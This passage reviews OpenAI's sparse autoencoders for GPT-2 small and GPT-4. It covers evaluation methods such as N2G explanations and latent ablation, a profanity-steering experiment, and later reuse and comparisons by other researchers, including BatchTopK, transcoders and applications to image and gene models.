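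Measuring precision with explanations in plain English would have required running GPT-4 on a very large amount of text. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" instead used Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that needs less compute and describes a latent by short token patterns. N2G takes a passage on which the latent fires and removes tokens from the start until it finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to see which matter, and turns the others into wildcards. N2G built each explanation from up to 16 passages, and the paper measured recall on another 16.

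The results varied widely between latents. One had 97% precision and 56% recall, and another had 6% and 5%. On average, latents were easiest to explain when the autoencoder had many of them and few were active at once. Recall for TopK latents was more than 1.5 times that for ReLU latents, and precision was only slightly lower. This suggests that TopK latents have fewer activations unrelated to their main pattern.

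Gao and colleagues then combined this test with the first one. They replaced the activation of every latent with the value that its N2G explanation predicted, decoded the result and ran GPT-2 small on it. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token only from the token before it. But they note that most of what the autoencoder reconstructs remained unexplained. N2G can express only short, very simple patterns, so a person might still be able to understand the unexplained part.

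### Removing latents one at a time

The last test measures how a latent affects the model's output, rather than what activates it. If a latent stands for one specific thing, removing it should change the model's scores for only a few next tokens. Gao and colleagues set one latent to zero at a time and recorded the change in every vocabulary token's score at that position and the next 15. They subtracted the median change at each position, since changing every score equally doesn't affect the prediction.

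They then divided the sum of the absolute changes by the Euclidean length of the vector of changes, squared this ratio, and divided by the number of entries. Lower values mean more concentrated effects. For example, with four scores, changes of (2, 0, 0, 0) give a ratio of 1 and a result of 1/4, or 25%. Changes of (1, −1, 1, −1) give a ratio of 2 and a result of 4/4, or 100%.

Latents in the GPT-2 small autoencoders scored 10–14%. Removing single dimensions of the residual stream scored 60%, close to the 64% expected for random numbers. The latents are clearly more selective, but 10–14% is equivalent to about 5,000 to 7,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at each position.

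### Choosing k and the layer

More latents generally improved all these measures, but no value of k was best for every measure. Increasing k made latents harder to explain with short patterns, but it improved the probes and concentrated the effects of removing a latent. Both gains reversed at k = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activation vector. At that setting, many latents were active most of the time, and Gao and colleagues found them noticeably less interpretable.

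The layer also matters when choosing among the 96 autoencoders. Gao and colleagues compared layers of GPT-2 small using the released settings of 32,768 latents and k = 32. Latents in earlier layers were easier to explain with short patterns, which fits the higher match counts Lin found there. Latents in later layers did better on the probes and had more concentrated effects. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction generally harmed the model's predictions more in later layers. Gao and colleagues ran most of their GPT-2 experiments on layer 8, after early results on the last layer looked worse.

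### The profanity latent

Gao and colleagues also tried using latents to change GPT-2 small's output. They searched an autoencoder with 131,072 latents and k = 32 for latents related to unsafe content. There were too many to read through, so they wrote a prompt by hand and chose some next tokens to count as positive and others to count as negative. For each latent, they calculated how strongly the difference between the two groups' scores would respond to a change in the latent's activation, then multiplied this by the activation. They inspected the latents with the highest results.

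This way, they quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. Holding the profanity latent at a negative value while the model generated text significantly reduced profanity in the output, though some remained where the model copied it from the prompt.

A latent is never negative in ordinary use of the released code, because ReLU removes negative values. Holding it below zero therefore pushes the activation away from the profanity direction, even where the latent would have been zero. The result is good evidence that the direction influences swearing, but weaker evidence that the latent is a practical safety control, because Gao and colleagues gave no rates of profanity and did not report whether the rest of the text got worse.

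### Uninterpretable latents and short contexts

Most latents in the GPT-2 small autoencoders seemed interpretable to Gao and colleagues, even when they looked at random activations instead of only the strongest. One, for instance, fired when an unexpected token broke a repeated pattern, and it made the model more likely to predict further breaks. Another fired inside nested quotation marks and raised the scores of tokens that close them.

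The most frequently active latents were less clear. In layer 8, the two densest always tracked position. One, active on about 40% of tokens, grew stronger later in the passage, and the other, active on about 35%, grew stronger toward the beginning. The third, active on about 30%, had a large and nearly constant value on the first token, but its many smaller activations elsewhere appeared meaningless. Some dense latents also had a partner whose decoder direction was almost exactly opposite. Gao and colleagues suspected that training had failed to find a better solution and that the partners existed to cancel stray activations.

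A large fraction of the random activations, especially on GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning, and OpenAI acknowledged having no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Gao and colleagues hoped that better methods and larger autoencoders would help. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents, compared with the 16 million it had trained. Even a complete set would describe only one point in the model and would not explain how earlier layers compute the features or how later layers use them.

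All the experiments used passages of 64 tokens, roughly 50 words of English. The version 5 autoencoders have the same limit. Neuronpedia's *0-res_post_128k-oai* (2024), the configuration page for one of them, gives a context size of 64. Training on such short passages includes no examples of a model keeping track of a long document or conversation, and Gao and colleagues thought that 64 tokens might be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

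## How others used the code, the weights and the method, 2024 to 2026

The method spread further than the code or weights that OpenAI released with it in June 2024, reaching much larger language models and models of images and human cells. Several projects that adopted the method used their own code.

### Loading and browsing the weights

Joseph Bloom had already trained his own autoencoders for GPT-2 small when he converted OpenAI's autoencoders to the format of SAELens, a library for training SAEs and loading them from many sources. Under the account name jbloom, he posted sets such as *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-128k-mlp-out-SAEs*, which covers the MLP output in all twelve layers and includes a file of benchmark statistics. SAELens users can load an autoencoder with just the names of a release and a location in the model.

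Neuronpedia, where Lin had explored the first release, lists the newer autoencoders under OpenAI's name. Visitors can again test their own sentences, and can also open a latent by its number or search the written explanations.

Even so, Bloom's own autoencoders seem to have become the more common choice. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, call them the de facto reference release for GPT-2 small, though they give no count of uses. One reason they chose Bloom's layer 8 autoencoder was that Neuronpedia had catalogued its latents thoroughly.

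### Separating a city's country from its continent

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, September 2024) was an early outside test of the weights. It tested whether SAEs store two related facts about a city in separate latents. If they do, a researcher should be able to change one fact without disturbing the other.

Suppose GPT-2 small is reading a prompt about Toronto. The researcher sets the latents thought to represent the country to the values they would have for Tokyo. The model should now place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. The score is the average of two percentages: how often the targeted fact changes correctly, and how often the other fact stays correct. Chaudhary and Geiger also ran the reverse test, changing the continent and keeping the country.

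They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small correctly identified. This gave 3,200 swaps, a fifth of which they held back for testing. For each of four sets of autoencoders, they trained a mask to select which latents to swap. The sets were OpenAI's TopK autoencoders, Bloom's ReLU autoencoders and two sets from Apollo Research. Apollo had trained both of its sets partly to preserve the model's predictions ("e2e"), and one of them also to preserve the activations in later layers ("e2e+ds").

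For comparison, they swapped individual dimensions of the residual stream, which they call neurons. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from labelled examples of the task.

| What the researchers swapped | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
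| OpenAI latents | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom latents | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo latents, e2e | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo latents, e2e+ds | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

OpenAI's autoencoders were the only ones to perform about as well as the neurons across all layers, but they did not clearly outperform them in any layer. A score near 70 is also weak evidence that a method separates country from continent, because swapping every dimension would change the country almost every time and still leave the continent right whenever the two cities shared one. The neuron mask for countries in layer 1 came close to this, swapping 89% of the dimensions. It changed the country in 96% of cases and kept the continent in only 46%.

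Reconstruction error accounts for some of the lower scores, because swapping latents means running the model on a reconstruction. Even with no latents swapped, OpenAI's reconstructions preserved only 95% of the model's knowledge of the cities in layer 1 and about 90% in layer 5. Bloom's preserved about half in layer 1, which probably explains much of their poor score there.

The DAS scores show that GPT-2 small holds the two facts in separate directions, which an SAE could in principle have found. But DAS had the advantage of labels, and the test covers only one pair of facts in one small model.

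### OpenAI's autoencoders as a baseline

Researchers also use the weights to judge new designs. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) measured OpenAI's layer 6 residual-stream autoencoder, which has 32,768 latents, alongside Bloom's. Every OpenAI latent fired at least once on their evaluation text, so none counted as dead.

| | Bloom | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 24,576 | 32,768 |
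| Average number active (L0) | 51 | 32 |
| Squared error per token | 0.214 | 0.294 |
| Increase in GPT-2's loss | 0.142 | 0.114 |

OpenAI's autoencoder did less damage to the model's predictions than Bloom's and used fewer active latents, despite its larger squared error. Their inputs differ slightly, since Bloom's autoencoders take the residual stream before a layer and OpenAI's take it after, so small differences in these results mean little.

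Yin and colleagues then replaced TopK with a smooth function whose shape is learned during training. The function adds 20 parameters to the autoencoder. After further training at the same L0, the squared error of OpenAI's autoencoder fell by 9% and the increase in loss fell from 0.114 to 0.096. Some of this improvement may come from the extra training, because they controlled for that only on another model, Pythia-160m. There, extra training alone lowered a TopK autoencoder's error from 0.0130 to 0.0129, and the learned function lowered it to 0.0124.

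### The code in image models and multi-layer autoencoders

In June 2026 OpenAI's repository had 589 stars and 68 forks on GitHub. These counts reflect interest and copying but do not measure how many people trained autoencoders with the code. Two research projects say they built on it.

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a model that generates an image from a text prompt in one to four steps. They credit OpenAI's repository, in the README for their code, as the basis of the sparse autoencoder component. The vector at each position in SDXL Turbo's 16 × 16 grid of activations takes the place of a token's vector, so images for 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million training vectors for each autoencoder.

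They trained a separate autoencoder for each of four blocks of the model, on the vector the block adds to the residual stream. They kept both TopK and the extra loss for dead latents. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 latents with k = 160, so one latent in 32 was active, compared with one in 1,024 for OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 autoencoders.

To test the latents, Surkov and colleagues generated images from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny with big eyes. Moving latents from one generation into the other transferred visual details more finely than moving neurons or whole activation vectors did. The latents also worked without retraining in the SDXL base model, which uses many more steps. The group trained another autoencoder on Flux-schnell, a newer image model, and showed example edits made with it.

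The other project is the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues, who based their implementation on OpenAI's repository and a library from the research group EleutherAI. They trained one autoencoder on the residual stream from every layer of a language model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They kept OpenAI's batch size and its weight for the dead-latent loss, but used passages of 2,048 tokens instead of 64. Most of their runs took 12 to 24 hours on a single consumer GPU.

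Lawson and colleagues found that, on a single token, a latent was usually active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. They had expected a latent to stay active in later layers once it switched on, because the residual stream carries information forward. The reconstructions were about as good as those of similarly trained single-layer autoencoders. But using the reconstructions in GPT-2 small raised its loss by 0.76 on average, far more than the 0.11 that Yin and colleagues measured for OpenAI's layer 6 autoencoder. The comparison is rough because the layers and test texts differed.

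### The method in other people's code

EleutherAI's library, now called *sparsify* (2024), is a separate implementation. Its developers say in the README that they roughly follow the recipe in OpenAI's paper, and they do not mention OpenAI's code. They considered TopK consistently better than the L1 penalty and had no plans to support it.

Sparsify also generates the activations it trains on, which OpenAI left to users. The user names a language model and a text dataset, and the library computes the activations during training without storing them. This saves disk space on large models, but each new experiment has to recompute the activations.

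EleutherAI also used Multi-TopK, the loss that lets users change k after training, to train *sae llama 3.1 8b 64x*, a set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The training used about 8.5 billion tokens.

Llama Scope is a larger collection of 256 autoencoders for the same language model. They cover every layer and its parts in sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, much as OpenAI's 96 autoencoders do for GPT-2 small. Llama Scope uses a modified version of TopK and has its own published training and visualization tools.

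EleutherAI's researchers also compared SAEs with transcoders, which Sparsify can train too. A transcoder has a similar sparse hidden layer, but it predicts a component's output from that component's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained both on the same model and data and found the transcoders' latents significantly more interpretable.

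Some later users kept only the core of the method. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses TopK, citing its success on GPT-4 and SDXL Turbo, but with an encoder that has no separate bias.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied TopK autoencoders to Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells that use genes in place of words. He trained the Geneformer autoencoders, which had 4,608 latents per layer and k = 32, on reconstruction error alone, without AuxK. Only 0.5% of the latents were dead, which fits OpenAI's finding that small autoencoders have less need of remedies such as AuxK.

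About half of Geneformer's live latents matched at least one known category of genes. For 50 of these, Kendiukhov set the latent to zero and compared the effect on genes in its category with the effect on other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, so the latents influenced the model's output roughly where expected. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, which indicates no selectivity, but for that test he had to substitute a uniform value for the real gene activity.

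Kendiukhov then tested whether the latents captured causal relationships between genes. Transcription factors are proteins that turn other genes on or off, and experiments have established many of their targets. He gave Geneformer cells in which one of 48 transcription factors had been suppressed, and the latents that responded matched the known targets for only three of the 48. Retraining the autoencoders on cells from more tissues raised this to five, and he concluded that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. That conclusion seems too strong, because he varied the training cells but not k or the number of latents. The autoencoders could still be missing something that Geneformer represents.

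### BatchTopK and the fixed number of latents

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the fixed k latents per token with an average of k. The encoder computes the pre-activations as before, but for a batch of B tokens, the activation rule keeps the B × k largest values in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero.

For a batch of two tokens with four latents and k = 2, TopK keeps the two largest values for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values in the batch.

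| | Pre-activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token B | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0.4 | 2 |

Token A has three strong latents and token B has one. If the latents' directions are at right angles and keeping all these values would reconstruct both vectors perfectly, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. Both rules keep four activations across the two tokens. TopK drops 3 and 0.5 for token A and 0.3 and 0.1 for token B, for a total error of 9.35. BatchTopK drops 0.5 for token A and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for token B, for a total error of 0.51.

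BatchTopK makes a token's latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, which would be awkward for studying a single sentence. After training, a fixed threshold therefore usually replaces the comparison across the batch, so the average number of active latents per token only approximates k. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small with a target of 32 and measured averages of about 31.

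BatchTopK consistently reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK. It performed about as well as JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, but BatchTopK lets researchers choose the average L0 directly. The developers of one open training library with eight kinds of SAE recommend BatchTopK as a good default.

### TopK in later comparisons

TopK autoencoders have continued to reconstruct activations better than ReLU ones. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, includes matched autoencoders of several types, and Yin and colleagues evaluated some of them on layer 8 of Pythia-160m. With about 160 active latents, TopK had a squared error of 0.0130 and raised the model's loss by 0.125. JumpReLU's results were similar, at 0.0134 and 0.116. A ReLU autoencoder with 122 active latents had an error of 0.0260 and raised the loss by 0.404, a gap that seems too large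 to be explained by its smaller number of active latents. These figures measure only how well the autoencoders preserve the model's activations and predictions.

Two autoencoders can also have the same reconstruction error but lose different information. Deshpande added a term to the training loss that compares what simple linear predictors can recover from the original activations with what they can recover from the reconstructions. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the mismatch by about 11% with almost no change in reconstruction error. The effect was similar with ordinary TopK, but the error rose by 0.8%. In a test on Pythia, the new term did not make concepts easier to detect from a few latents.

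A more serious problem is that training the same autoencoder twice can produce different latents. If a latent appears in one run but not another, it is hard to know whether it reflects the language model or an accident of training. In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues studied this with GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and two image models. They trained six kinds of SAE, including TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU, each from three random starting points. They paired latents across runs and measured how similar their decoder directions were and how closely their activations correlated.

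Choi and colleagues compared the six SAE types with their own method, ConSDL, which has no encoder and searches for the best activations for each vector separately. Averaged over the four models, ConSDL scored 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for activations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reported gains imply averages of about 0.71 and 0.57 for the six SAE types. Among the six, TopK and ReLU were relatively consistent in their activations but less so in their directions. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and it was not tested on models with billions of parameters.

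They also made artificial data from known directions to check which ones each autoencoder recovered. Each example had 60 active directions on average, and every direction was equally likely to be active. The table gives the average similarity between the learned directions and the true ones.

| Number of true directions | 3,072 | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
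| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

TopK failed earlier than ReLU as the number of directions grew. With 12,288 directions, TopK found fewer of the true ones than ReLU but reconstructed the data better, explaining 40% of the variance with 60 active latents, while ReLU explained 27% with 87. Real activations may be easier or harder than this artificial data, but the result is a good reason not to use reconstruction error to judge whether the latents are real.

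On GPT-2 small, TopK did well at putting recognizable information in individual latents, but BatchTopK and ReLU did about as well. Choi and colleagues measured how well the most useful latents separated the two answers in 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. TopK and BatchTopK both scored 0.75 with one latent and 0.80 with five, while ReLU scored 0.74 and 0.79.

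### SAEs against simpler methods

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether an SAE is better than working with the activations directly. In their task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model got 239 of 300 prompts right. The researchers then tried to predict its failures from the activations in layer 8.

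A simple classifier using the 100 most informative latents from Bloom's autoencoder scored 0.927 on the same kind of scale. One using the 768 numbers of the residual stream scored 0.929, so the autoencoder did not improve prediction.

It did give a lead that a person could read. The latent most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys" on Neuronpedia, and it fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on only 19 of the other 255, so the weakness was real. Removing the latent did not help, as accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the study with five random seeds, the problem with "the keys" appeared every time, but this latent had the strongest association with failure only once.

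The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody has labels in advance, because both the classifier and DAS need examples of what they are meant to find. Neither would have led a researcher to look at the word "keys". The image-editing results of Surkov and colleagues are also evidence that latents can outperform neurons at changing a model's output. But a hypothesis drawn from an SAE still needs the kind of check that the "keys" latent failed.
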